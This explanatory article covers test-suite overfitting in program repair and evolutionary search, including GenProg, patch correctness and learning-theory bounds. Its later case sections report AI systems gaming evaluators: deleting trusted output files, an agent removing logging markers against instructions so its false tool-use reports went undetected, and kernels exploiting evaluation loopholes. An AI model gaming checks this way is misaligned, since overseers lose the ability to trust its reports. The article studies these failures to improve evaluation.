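# Test-suite overfitting in genetic programming and automated program repair

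## How tests guide program search and how a wrong program can pass

Test-suite overfitting occurs when an automatic method writes or repairs a program that passes every test available to it but still does not do what its users wanted. It arises in genetic programming, which evolves programs by a process modelled on natural selection, and in automated program repair, which searches for a change that removes a fault from a program. Both fields use tests as their working definition of success, mostly because software projects have tests but few keep a formal specification of what their code should do. Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury (2022), in a survey of program repair, treat the lack of a specification as a central difficulty of the field, since tests describe the intended behaviour only in part. Language models that rewrite code until the tests pass have the same problem.

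### Tests, oracles and harnesses

A test runs a program on some input, or performs some action on it, and checks the result. A test suite is a finite set of tests. SWEBOK, a standard guide to software engineering knowledge, defines testing in *Chapter 4* as checking expected behaviour on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite domain. Even when the domain is finite, a suite may cover very little of it. A function of two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and its suite might try ten.

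Take a function that should return the larger of two whole numbers but contains a fault:

```
int larger(int a, int b) {
    int result = b;
    result = a;
    return result;
}
```

The line `result = a;` overwrites the second number with the first regardless of which is larger, so the function always returns its first argument. Suppose its suite has two tests. The test `larger(4, 4)` passes because the function returns 4, as it should. The test `larger(2, 7)` fails because the function returns 2 instead of 7.

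The test oracle determines that 7 is right and 2 is wrong. Here it is an assertion, a line of test code that compares the result with a number the programmer wrote down. It could also be a reference program, a specification or a person looking at the output. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues use "test oracle problem" to mean the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour on a given input. If nobody has automated the oracle, a person has to judge the output.

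The test harness is the set of scripts that run the tests and report passes and failures to the search. The search receives nothing else, so it optimizes for whatever the harness checks, even if the check is sloppy. If the harness ran `larger(2, 7)` and checked only for exit code 0, which signals that a program finished without an error, the faulty function would pass. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, call such a check a weak proxy, meaning that it tests for something easier than correct output.

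### Genetic programming

*ARJA* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2017) describes the standard loop of genetic programming. It starts with a population of candidate programs, usually random ones, and gives each a fitness score for how well it does the task. The programs with better scores become parents. Crossover combines pieces of two parents into new programs, mutation makes a random change to a program, and the results form the next generation. The loop repeats until a program scores high enough or time runs out.

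Classic genetic programming scores each program on fitness cases, each of which pairs an input with its desired output. Someone who wants the formula x² + x might supply the cases 0 → 0, 1 → 2 and 2 → 6, and score each evolved formula by how many cases it gets right or by how far off its answers are. For decades the evolved programs were small, often a single symbolic expression. Program repair made the method usable on large software by starting from an existing program that does nearly everything right, so evolution only has to find a small change.

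### GenProg, step by step

The best-known repair system of this kind is GenProg, which works on C programs. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) give its full algorithm in *GenProg*. The input is the source code, at least one failing test that triggers the bug, and passing tests that represent the behaviour to keep. One of their cases is nullhttpd, a small web server that did not check the length a visitor declared for incoming data. A negative length let an attacker overflow a block of memory and take over the machine. The failing test sends a known attack and then requests the front page, and it passes only if the server returns the correct page. Six passing tests make ordinary requests to fetch pages or submit data.

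GenProg begins with fault localisation, a guess at where the bug is based on which statements each test executes. A statement that runs only on the failing test gets weight 1.0. A statement that also runs on a passing test gets a small weight, 0.01 or zero in the journal paper's experiments. GenProg never modifies a statement that the failing test does not reach. If the passing tests for the web server only fetched pages, these weights would direct changes to the code that handles submitted data. The bug is in that code, but no passing test would detect whether a change broke something else there.

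Mutation then edits the weighted statements. It changes only whole statements, not the expressions inside them, so it cannot turn `a < b` into `a <= b`. In the journal version, it deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements, with equal probability. GenProg copies every inserted statement from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably included it in another. This was true of nullhttpd, where another function in the server checked the length, and the final five-line repair routes submitted data through that function.

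Most later studies examine a version of GenProg that differs from the earlier one in several details. In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) dropped the swap edit, which had succeeded up to ten times less often than the other edits, and added replace, which deletes a statement and inserts another at the same spot. The literature usually uses "GenProg" to mean the version with delete, insert and replace. They also stored each candidate as a list of edits instead of a whole program, because a population of full programs did not fit in memory for at least 36 of their 105 bugs. They copied a statement only if some test executes it and its variables exist at the destination. The share of candidates that failed to compile fell from an average of 32% in the earlier work to under 10%.

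Crossover changed with the representation. The journal version picks a cut-off point along the weighted statements and swaps everything after it between two parents. The later version pools both parents' edits and drops each edit with probability one half.

To score a candidate, GenProg compiles it, runs the tests and takes a weighted count of the passes:

fitness = W₊ × (originally passing tests that it passes) + W₋ × (originally failing tests that it passes)

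The journal paper sets W₊ to 1 and W₋ to 10, values that Le Goues and colleagues chose by rule of thumb to emphasize the bug. If the original program passes six tests and fails one, it scores 6, and a program that passes all seven scores 16. A variant that passes the test the original failed but fails the other six scores 10, so it ranks above the original as a parent for the next generation. The later version gives the originally failing test only twice the weight of each other test, so the variant scores 2, below the original's 6, and a program that passes all seven scores 8.

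Neither weighting does much to guide the search towards a good patch. When a single failing test reveals the bug, an edit that goes halfway to a fix scores no higher than a useless one. Qi and colleagues argue that genetic search can then easily degenerate into random search. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) similarly describes large plateaus, where many different patches have the same score. The patch that the search finds therefore depends heavily on which kinds of passing patch are easiest to find by chance.

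The journal experiments used a population of 40 and at most ten generations for each parameter setting. A variant that does not compile scores zero and is discarded. The search stops at the first variant that passes every test, without checking whether it behaves sensibly on other inputs.

That first success typically contains at least ten times more changes than the repair needs. GenProg therefore minimises it by delta debugging, which removes groups of changes, reruns the tests and keeps the removals that don't cause a test to fail. It stops when removing any single remaining change would make some test fail, which leaves a patch of 5.1 lines on average. Because minimisation uses the same test suite as the search, it also removes changes that matter only on untested inputs.

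GenProg is an example of generate-and-validate repair, which produces many candidate patches and keeps those that pass the suite. Semantics-based repair instead derives constraints from the tests and synthesises code to satisfy them. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, explain how one such tool, Angelix, works. Angelix replaces a suspicious expression with an unknown, runs a test normally up to that point, and then tracks the unknown symbolically to find the values that would lead to the expected output. A solver then builds an expression with those values from the available parts. Suppose the parts are x, y and subtraction, and the test expects 1 when x is 1 and y is 2. Both `y - x` and `x` pass. If the faulty code was `x - y`, Angelix may choose `y - x`, because it favours patches that preserve the original structure. This is a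 sensible tie-break, but the test gives no reason to choose either expression, and they produce different results for other inputs, such as 2 and 3 when x is 3 and y is 5.

### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

In their journal paper, Le Goues and colleagues define a repair as a set of changes that makes the program pass a set of tests, and they note that this definition makes all such patches "acceptable". GenProg's developers used "repair" in this sense when they reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) compares this usage with a stricter one, which also requires a patch to be correct and acceptable to the developer. The field now uses separate terms for these patches. A plausible patch passes every test in the suite used to validate it. A correct patch makes the program behave as intended, including on untested inputs. An overfitting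 patch is plausible but not correct.

In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of overfitting, which can occur in the same patch. They divide all possible inputs into I_bug, where the original program goes wrong, and I_correct, where it is right. R is the set of inputs in I_bug that the patch fixes, and B is the set of inputs in I_correct that it breaks. A perfect patch has R = I_bug and B empty. If R covers only part of I_bug, the patch is an incomplete fix, and the bug remains for some inputs that the tests did not cover. If B is not empty, the patch has caused a regression.

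In `larger`, I_bug contains every pair in which the second number is bigger, and I_correct contains the rest. Most repairs one might try amount to putting a condition on the line `result = a;`.

The correct patch runs that line only if `a > b`. A second patch special-cases the failing input, running the line unless `a` is 2 and `b` is 7. A third deletes the line, so the function always returns its second argument. A fourth runs the line whenever `b` is not 7, which looks like a general rule although the 7 is taken from the test. All four are plausible. The table shows their results on the suite's two tests and on two more that the search did not use, with wrong answers marked.

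| Version | (4, 4) in suite | (2, 7) in suite | (1, 6) unseen | (9, 7) unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2, wrong | 1, wrong | 9 |
| Runs the line if `a > b` | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Special-cases (2, 7) | 4 | 7 | 1, wrong | 9 |
| Deletes the line | 4 | 7 | 6 | 7, wrong |
| Runs the line if `b` is not 7 | 4 | 7 | 1, wrong | 7, wrong |

The special-casing patch is only an incomplete fix. It corrects the result for one pair of numbers and breaks none, and any other test with a bigger second number will reveal the fault. The deletion fixes every input that had the bug but breaks every input where the first number is bigger, so a test such as (9, 7) catches it. It went undetected only because the suite's one passing test used two equal numbers, for which either argument is the right answer. The patch that checks whether `b` differs from 7 leaves some buggy inputs unfixed and breaks some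 that were correct.

The result also depends on which patches each method can produce. GenProg could make the deletion in a single edit but could not make the correct patch, because the program contains no comparison to copy. A semantics-based tool that can synthesise a missing condition can produce all four patches, but the tests don't single out the correct one. They require only that the condition be false when `a` is 2 and `b` is 7.

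The tests on (1, 6) and (9, 7) are held-out tests, used only to evaluate the search's result. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) took this design from machine learning. They call the tests used to build a patch training tests, and say that a patch overfits when it passes all of those but fails some held-out tests. Passing the held-out tests too is good evidence that a patch is correct, but not proof, since they are also finite. Deciding whether a plausible patch is correct, by tool or by person, is called patch correctness assessment. It often relies on comparing the patch with the reference patch, which is the fix the developers wrote.

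The term "training tests" can cause confusion when a language model does the repair, because the model has training data of its own. That data may include the reference patch for a benchmark bug, and the model may reproduce the patch from memory. Such a patch is correct and passes held-out tests, but it inflates the estimate of how well the model would handle a bug whose fix is not in its training data. An overfitting patch, by contrast, is wrong regardless of what the model trained on. Because held-out tests can expose an overfitting patch but not a memorised correct one, an evaluator also needs bugs whose fixes postdate the training data. Both problems can occur together if the training data includes the held-out tests, because the model could then special-case those tests and they would no longer reliably expose overfitting.

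## Theory of what a finite set of tests can establish

A failing test shows that a program is wrong, provided the oracle is right, but a passing test shows only that the program handles that one input. Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show that a program has bugs, but never that it has none. His example was a circuit at his university for multiplying two 27-bit integers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Anyone who treats such a device as a black box can only sample its inputs, and a sample may miss whole classes of critical cases. In a lecture, *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra recommended studying the device's structure instead, so that a person can argue that if certain cases work, all the others must too.

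Generate-and-validate repair judges candidate programs as black boxes. Although GenProg does track which statements each test executes, it accepts or rejects a finished candidate on test results alone. Passing the tests cannot prove the candidate correct unless they cover every input. Passing random tests can still show that it is probably correct on most inputs, and learning theory gives the number of tests needed.

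### A bound for a finite space of programs

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive the standard result in *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014). Let H be the set of candidates a search could return, and |H| its size. Suppose the test suite consists of m inputs drawn independently at random from the inputs of interest, and call a candidate bad if it gives wrong answers on more than a fraction ε of the inputs of interest.

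A bad candidate passes one random test with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most |H| bad candidates. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound, so

P(some bad candidate passes all m tests) ≤ |H| (1 − ε)ᵐ

Having m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε is enough to keep this risk below some level δ, because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε).

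For a space of 1,500 candidates, an error rate of 5% and a risk of 5%, m must be at least ln(30,000)/0.05, or about 207 tests. (Solving the first formula directly gives 201.) For a million candidates, the answer is about 337. The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the size of the space, so a space almost 700 times larger needs 130 more tests. A single candidate, written by someone who never saw the tests, would need only 60. The other 147 compensate for choosing among 1,500 programs after seeing which ones pass.

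With ten tests, the formula gives no guarantee. A candidate that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes ten random tests about 60% of the time, so if all 1,500 candidates were wrong that often, about 900 would pass on average.

The bound on bad candidates holds even if H contains no correct program. For example, GenProg cannot build the correct patch for `larger`, the two-number function described earlier. With 207 random tests, it would most likely return no patch, which is the right outcome.

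### Where real test suites depart from the bound

Programmers usually choose tests by hand, and hand-picked tests can be much worse or much better than random ones. Each of the three wrong patches for `larger` fails on about half of all pairs of 32-bit integers, so ten random pairs would expose any given one with a probability of about 99.9%. All three passed the actual suite, partly because one of its two tests used equal numbers, which random sampling would produce about once in four billion draws. On the other hand, the attack on the nullhttpd web server sends a negative length, which a random sample of ordinary visits would hardly ever include. No formula converts a number of hand-picked passes into an error rate. Even a valid error rate may not matter for a security bug, since an attacker chooses the input and needs only one that works.

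Real suites are also small. GenProg had seven tests for nullhttpd, far below even the 60 that a single candidate would need.

Running the same tests on thousands of candidates does not in itself invalidate the bound, because the union bound covers every candidate in H. But the bound requires H to be fixed before anyone looks at the tests. GenProg uses the tests to choose which statements to edit and copy, so the suite partly determines H. Anyone applying the formula would therefore have to count every patch that GenProg might have tried under any suite, which is many more than it could reach on one run.

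*SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem in programming by example, where a tool writes a program to match given inputs and outputs. One task was to find the first four words in a string and put commas between them. After one example, about 10⁴² programs still fitted, and the formula required 2,018 more examples for an error rate of 5% at a risk of 2%. After twelve examples, only 18 programs fitted, and the formula required 137 more. These had to be new examples, because all 18 programs had already passed the first twelve. The total of 149 is less than a tenth of 2,018.

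Wang and colleagues also ran two synthesisers with and without this procedure. Given either four random examples or the two to ten supplied with a benchmark, one synthesiser found the right program in 0 of 16 tasks and the other in 36 of 59. When SynGuar set the number of examples, on average 197 for one tool and 357 for the other, they found it in 14 of 16 and 53 of 59. But SynGuar needs an oracle that supplies the right output for as many inputs as it requests, and someone repairing a faulty program rarely has one.

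Those 36 successes on a handful of examples also show how pessimistic the bound is. It adds up the chances of failure as if no two bad candidates could pass the same set of tests. In practice, many candidates are variants of one mistake, and a test that exposes one exposes the others. The bound also holds for every way of choosing among the candidates that pass, including the worst way. A tool that ranks candidates well might pick the correct patch after two tests. So the bound gives no assurance against overfitting when a suite has fewer than 207 tests, but a suite that small is not evidence that a patch overfits.

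### Overfitting and the expressiveness of the grammar

If a larger space needs more tests, giving a tool more ways to write a program ought to make overfitting worse. Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this in *Overfitting in Synthesis* for syntax-guided synthesis, where the user supplies a logical specification and a grammar defining the expressions the tool may use. The tools they studied work in rounds. In each round, a learner proposes a program that fits all the examples so far, and a verification oracle either proves that the program meets the specification or returns a counterexample, which is added to the examples for the next round.

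"Overfitting in Synthesis: Theory and Practice" defines the potential for overfitting as the number of expressions in the grammar that fit the examples but violate the specification. Enlarging the grammar cannot reduce this number, because the larger grammar still contains every wrong expression in the smaller one.

They also prove that a sufficiently expressive grammar makes overfitting unavoidable. Suppose the functions give yes/no answers on four possible inputs. There are then only eight possible examples (four inputs times two outputs), and each can single out at most one function. If the grammar can express nine functions, then for at least one of them, every example the user could pick also fits a wrong alternative. The general theorem extends this counting argument to m examples.

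A related "no free lunch" theorem concerns the number of counterexamples a learner needs. If the grammar can express only one function, the learner needs none, but it can solve very few problems. If the grammar can express every function from a finite set of inputs to a set of outputs, then for every learner there is some problem on which it needs an example for every input. Another learner might solve that problem immediately by proposing the right answer first. So no learner can do well on every problem, but a learner can still do well on the problems it gets if its preferences suit them.

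Padhi and colleagues ran five tools on 180 problems with six grammars, from one that allowed only equality tests to one with arbitrary integer arithmetic. Each problem was to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass through a loop and helps prove the program correct. Every tool failed on some problems that it had solved with a simpler grammar. Adding multiplication by constants, for instance, made one tool, CVC4, fail on 21 such problems.

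Overfitting accounts for only part of this, since a bigger space also takes longer to search. Counting the rounds taken by one tool, LoopInvGen, helps separate the two causes. Among cases where a richer grammar slowed the tool, the number of rounds rose in 27%, which suggests overfitting, and stayed the same in 67%, which suggests that only the search took longer. One problem went from 19 rounds and 0.32 seconds with a simple grammar to 88 rounds and 68 seconds with the richest. Along the way, LoopInvGen proposed conditions such as (m − n)(x − y) = 1, which fitted the examples but were unlikely to hold generally.

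Their first remedy, PLearn, runs copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different grammar, and returns the first solution. With it, failures tended to decrease as the grammar grew. Running up to six copies takes a lot of computation, so they also built a single-threaded version, hybrid enumeration, which interleaves the grammars and never generates the same expression twice. On the competition's benchmarks, it solved 117 problems in 429 seconds, while the winning version of LoopInvGen solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

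The remedy depends on the oracle, which rejects a wrong program from a simple grammar so that the search continues. Test-based repair has no such second check, so a repair tool that tried deletions first on `larger` would stop at the deletion. Padhi and colleagues exclude tools for which the examples are the whole specification, because any program that fits the examples then counts as correct. Repair falls in between, since its users want more than the tests check but have no oracle to supply the next counterexample. The argument about larger grammars still applies if patches are judged against the intended behaviour. The trade-off also applies, since a tool that can write comparisons gains new wrong patches for `larger` along with the correct one.

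A language model that writes its own tests may write ones that don't match what the user meant. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, analyse a model that writes code and tests from a task description and revises both after running them. They split the value of a solution into an observable part, the share of tests that pass, and a hidden part, which corrects for any mismatch between the tests and the user's intent. Running code shows how a library behaves but not what an ambiguous description was supposed to mean, so their bound on the model's losses includes a term that execution feedback cannot reduce. The bound assumes that the model samples each solution in proportion to the probability that it is the best one, and they have only indirect evidence for this. In their experiments with seven open-weight models, feedback did help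 most where the hidden part was small.

### Comparisons that tests cannot settle

Dijkstra's asymmetry also limits what researchers can learn about repair methods. Suppose two selection policies, A and B, each choose one patch per bug from the same pool of candidates. The better policy is the one that chooses a correct patch more often, but some patches that pass every test have not been reviewed, so their correctness is unknown. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) computes the smallest and largest lead that A could have over B, allowing each unknown patch to be either correct or incorrect. The comparison is decided if this range excludes zero, because the unknown patches cannot change which policy is better, and open otherwise.

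Nafis gives an example with four bugs. Patches a and b have passed all their tests, but no one has reviewed them. Each letter also stands for 1 if that patch is correct and 0 if it is not.

| Bug | A's choice | B's choice | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches the developer's fix | Failed a test | 1 |
| 2 | Same patch as B | Same patch as A | 0 |
| 3 | Patch a | Failed a test | a |
| 4 | Failed a test | Patch b | −b |

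A's lead in success rate is (1 + a − b)/4, which could be from 0 to 50 percentage points, so A may be ahead or tied. If a new test shows that b is wrong, the range narrows to 25 to 50 points and A is ahead. If a new test shows instead that a is wrong, the range narrows to 0 to 25 points and a tie is still possible. Patch b is therefore the better one to test if there is time for only one.

Without bug 1, the lead is (a − b)/3. Tests can show that a patch of unknown status is incorrect, but not that it is correct. If tests refute both patches, the policies tie. If they refute only b, the lead is a/3, which might still be zero. Establishing a winner therefore requires evidence beyond testing that one patch is correct, such as a review of a, along with a test that refutes b.

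The same arithmetic gives a general rule. An unknown patch adds nothing to A's lead if it is wrong. If it is correct, it adds some weight, which is negative when B is more likely to choose it. A failed test shows that a patch is wrong and so removes its contribution. Failed tests therefore move both ends of the range of possible leads towards the lead A would have if every unknown patch were wrong. Nafis calls this lead the all-wrong value, and it can be computed before testing from the patches already known to be correct. If it is zero, tests can never decide the comparison, which is the refutation limit. This happens, for example, when no patch other than the developer's fix is known to be correct and both policies choose that fix whenever it is in the pool.

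A value just above zero may be little better than zero in practice. In one of Nafis's campaigns, the value was 0.05 points. Tests would have had to refute at least 157 of the 159 relevant patches to decide the comparison, but they refuted 133.

Nafis applied the method to 55,466 candidate patches for 488 bugs in Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, to compare a learned selector with 16 alternatives. Although just 3.9% of the patches had no label, the existing labels settled only 12 of the 16 comparisons. The usual practice of counting unlabelled patches as incorrect would have given the selector a win in three of the other four. Further evidence settled all four in the selector's favour, but two to nine wrong labels would be enough to reopen them, whereas reopening any of the original 12 would take at least 29.

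One of the four had an all-wrong value of zero, and 34.7 container-hours of testing across three campaigns did not settle it. A re-run lasting 0.8 hours settled it by showing that copies of the developer's fix, which the archive had wrongly recorded as failing, pass the tests. The copies counted as correct because they matched the developer's fix, and passing the tests only removed the evidence against them.

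Before a later campaign, Nafis published predictions for eight comparisons that were still open, and all eight held. For seven, Nafis predicted that the comparison would stay open, estimating a less than 10% chance in each case that testing would decide it. One of those seven predictions could have failed only if a label already in use was wrong, because its all-wrong value was zero. The eighth prediction was more informative, since Nafis gave a 99.9% chance that testing would decide the comparison, and the first patch to fail decided it.

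## Case reports of programs that passed by deleting, emptying or stalling

GenProg's developers ran into overfitting as soon as they started using the system. Weimer's slides for a 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, list several useless programs that passed a check. Each case gets only a few lines, with no code and no count of runs, but the slides are the closest thing to a first-hand record because Weimer helped create GenProg. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes about evolutionary computing, retells three of the cases. Weimer is a co-author, so the retelling is not independent confirmation.

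Case reports like these can show that a search sometimes returns such programs and how the programs passed the check, but not how often this happens, because nobody counted the successful runs or the less interesting failures. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, which favours the strangest outcomes.

### Requirements missing from the tests

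The earliest case is nullhttpd, a web server with an overflow bug in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to submit data. GenProg had five passing tests, such as fetching index.html with a GET request, and one exploit that used POST. It returned a server with the POST feature removed.

The five tests checked some of the server's ordinary work, and none of them can have depended on POST. The exploit test checked whether the attack still succeeded, and an attack through POST cannot succeed on a server without POST. No test required an ordinary POST submission to work. Weimer reports that adding a sixth test led to a high-quality repair, but doesn't say what the test did. It may well have been a submission, since GenProg kept POST in the journal paper's experiment, where the passing tests included submissions.

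In the second case, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes sorted incorrectly. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order, and GenProg returned a program that always outputs an empty list. This program passed because an empty list has no items out of order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

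More inputs would have helped with nullhttpd but not with sorting. An empty list passes the sorted-order check whatever the input, so a program that always returns one would have passed all 207 random tests from the learning-theory bound, or any larger number. Weimer says that more tests gave a better repair for sorting too, but those tests must have checked something besides order.

Lehman and colleagues claim more broadly that in all their repair cases, changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to improved programs. Neither source explains how anyone judged the improved programs, and a patch that passes a sixth test is still only a plausible patch. Other researchers later checked the claim, partly by re-running repair tools with stronger tests.

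Weimer summarizes the problem with a formula in which repair quality is the minimum of the technique's quality and the test suite's quality. The formula is a useful warning against relying on a better search algorithm alone, but it is too strict if taken literally, because a tool that ranks its candidates well can produce better repairs than its tests require.

### Interference with the checking

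A third case comes from experiments on repairing binary and assembly code. Each test compared the program's output in your-output.txt with the correct output in trusted-output.txt. GenProg's fix was to delete trusted-output.txt and output nothing. This passed, evidently because the test treated a missing file as matching an empty output. The test should have failed whenever the trusted file was missing, or better still, the harness could have kept that file where the candidate program couldn't change or delete it.

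In Lehman and colleagues' version, the fitness function rewarded output that was close to the targets, and one candidate deleted all the target files when it ran. After that, every candidate received a perfect score, including those that had deleted nothing. The researchers saw many perfect solutions appear at once after several generations, inspected them, and found that they were still broken. The slides mention only one file and no effect on other candidates. The two accounts may describe different experiments, or one may be simplified or embellished.

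The remedy depends on which account is right. If a deletion affects only the program that made it, the harness only needs to fail any test whose trusted file is missing. If all the candidates share the files, that rule would make every later candidate fail, however good, unless the harness also restored the files before each run.

### Evasion of a resource limit

Candidate programs often contain infinite loops, so the GenProg team limited how much processor time each could use. Some candidates instead slept forever, which uses almost no processor time, so they stayed under the limit while the search waited for them. The team needed to limit elapsed time.

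Neither account reports that a sleeping program passed the functional tests, so this may not be a case of a plausible patch. Selection also need not have favoured sleeping, although both accounts describe it as a way around the limit. Random edits will produce some programs that loop and some that sleep, and a limit on processor time removes only those that loop.

Weimer lists other problems under the same heading of sandboxing, which means isolating a program so that it cannot harm the system running it. Some candidates killed the shell that had started them. Some used so much memory that Linux began killing other processes, including GenProg. Others emailed developers so often that Amazon's cloud service sent a spam warning. None of this would obviously raise a candidate's score. Since GenProg only reuses existing statements, the code that slept or sent email was presumably already in the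 program, and an edit made it run at the wrong time or endlessly.

Putting limits only on the tests was not enough either. Some programs, such as language interpreters, run as part of their own build, so a bad edit can cause an infinite loop during compilation. The team had prepared only for infinite loops in tests.

### Weimer's screening questions

Weimer suggests asking three questions about any test before using it for repair:

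- Can the empty program pass it?
- Can an infinite loop pass it?
- Can a program that always crashes pass it?

Weimer gives two examples of weak tests. The first passes any program that finishes within ten seconds, including an empty program, or one that crashes at once if nothing else checks for crashes. The second passes any program whose output does not contain a certain bad string, including a program with no output. Checking for crashes matters in practice, because a harness error once made GenProg count crashes of PHP as passes.

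The questions are easy to ask, but they would have caught only one of the four cases above, the sorted-order test, which an empty program passes. An empty program fails the nullhttpd tests, which require the server to return real pages, and it fails the file comparison as long as the trusted file exists. A limit on processor time does stop an ordinary infinite loop. For nullhttpd, it is more useful to ask whether the program would still pass with a whole feature removed, and for the trusted file, what a candidate can write to while the test runs.

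Weimer also found faulty tests in large open-source projects. One passed only if the date was before 31 December 2012, so from then on even a correct program would fail it. Another generated a random ID starting with 999 but, because of a typo, checked whether it started with 9996. If the next character is a random digit, that test passes about one time in ten whatever the program does, and a search that tries hundreds of useless edits will soon find one that appears to fix the bug. GenProg therefore first checks that the original program compiles, passes the tests it should pass and fails the ones that show the bug. This check reliably catches an expired test, but it will usually miss the one with the typo if that test is supposed to show the bug.

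### Evaluator exploits in language-model-driven search

Newer systems keep the evolutionary loop but have a language model make the edits. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the model rewrites some of the better programs in the population, and a user-written evaluator scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

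One problem is to find the fewest triangles a large network can contain, given the share of its pairs of nodes that are linked. The exact answer was already known. Plotted on a graph, it is a curve of arcs that bulge upwards, and no network lies below it. AlphaEvolve had to produce 100 networks, each giving one point on or above the curve. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, where smaller was better.

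A straight line between two points on the same arc runs below the arc, where no network exists. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that these lines cut off as much of the arcs as possible, which made its area smaller than the true minimum. The individual points could all be valid, because the error was in the straight lines the evaluator used between them. Georgiev and colleagues noticed because the score was better than the known optimum, but on an unsolved problem it might have looked like a discovery. They replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every network, and the search then converged to the known curve.

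Tao (2025), one of the paper's four authors, gives another example in the blog post *math discovery at scale*. The task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first evaluator accepted distances that were equal up to a tiny numerical error, and AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so that their distances were indistinguishable. The score in the paper prevents this by dividing each corner's error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, which penalizes crowded corners. With that score, AlphaEvolve found polygons with three equidistant corners for each corner but none with four, and a polygon with four may not exist.

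Tao writes that designing an evaluator without such loopholes takes non-trivial human effort. One remedy is to use exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which tracks the range in which a number must lie. Another is to assume the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain. The moving sofa problem asks for the largest shape that fits around a corner in a corridor. Its evaluator counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the move. If it had checked only separate moments, a sofa could have passed through the wall between checks. With the strict score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the known best sofa.

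The paper also reports a case of ordinary overfitting, with no loophole in how individual answers were scored. The task, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, was to find the fewest rectangular tiles that can be placed on a square grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The prompt called for a program that works for grids of any size, but the evaluator tested only grids whose side length is a perfect square. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for those grids. Georgiev and colleagues plotted one program's results for other sizes, and it was optimal for only some of them.

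*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a case closer to the deleted trusted file. In this 2025 experiment, a coding agent repeatedly modified its own code, and one goal was to stop it from falsely reporting that it had used a tool. The evaluator detected false reports by checking for special markers that the agent logged whenever it used a tool. One version of the agent removed the logging, despite an instruction not to change the markers, and scored highly without solving the problem. The experimenters had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself, and they found that this kind of exploit was more frequent when the functions were visible. Hiding them was not enough because the agent could still change the logging they relied on.

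The most public case is Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer", which used language models and evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on a graphics processor. In February 2025, the company announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, which outsiders could not reproduce. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later statement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check for correct output in a number of cases.

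A team at the company then examined the benchmark, KernelBench, in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new version of their search on 200 KernelBench tasks, which compare kernels with the standard PyTorch code for the same calculation. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they excluded flawed tasks. They blame much of the difference on exploited loopholes. However, they excluded more than 80 tasks, most of them only because the PyTorch code was inefficient. A correct kernel can get an inflated speedup on such a task, so the fall doesn't measure only the effect of wrong programs.

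Their two examples of "cheating" kernels show that cheating can be hard to distinguish from legitimate optimization. One ran 51 times faster than PyTorch at multiplying by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere off its diagonal. It multiplied each row by one number, as a competent programmer would, while the PyTorch code did the full multiplication. The other was about 124 times faster. Its task averaged several values into one and then applied softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so the kernel just returned 1. That is correct for every input to the task as written, but the task no longer tests the long calculation that comes before the softmax.

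Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that checks each kernel on several input shapes and starting values. Kernels for two simple operations still overfitted, losing speed on input shapes that the search had not used, but kernels for a more complex operation, a block of an image-recognition network, kept their speed advantage. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) used hidden tests with four different distributions of input values to check kernels written by seven frontier models, and found that the models still frequently hard-coded kernels for specific values instead of writing general algorithms.

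## Benchmark experiments on evolved and synthesised programs

Benchmark experiments measure how often a search returns a program that passes its tests but is wrong. Case reports can't show this frequency. Experimenters choose problems whose right answers they know, run a search many times on each problem (often 100), and try the programs it returns on inputs that the search never used.

### The generalisation rate

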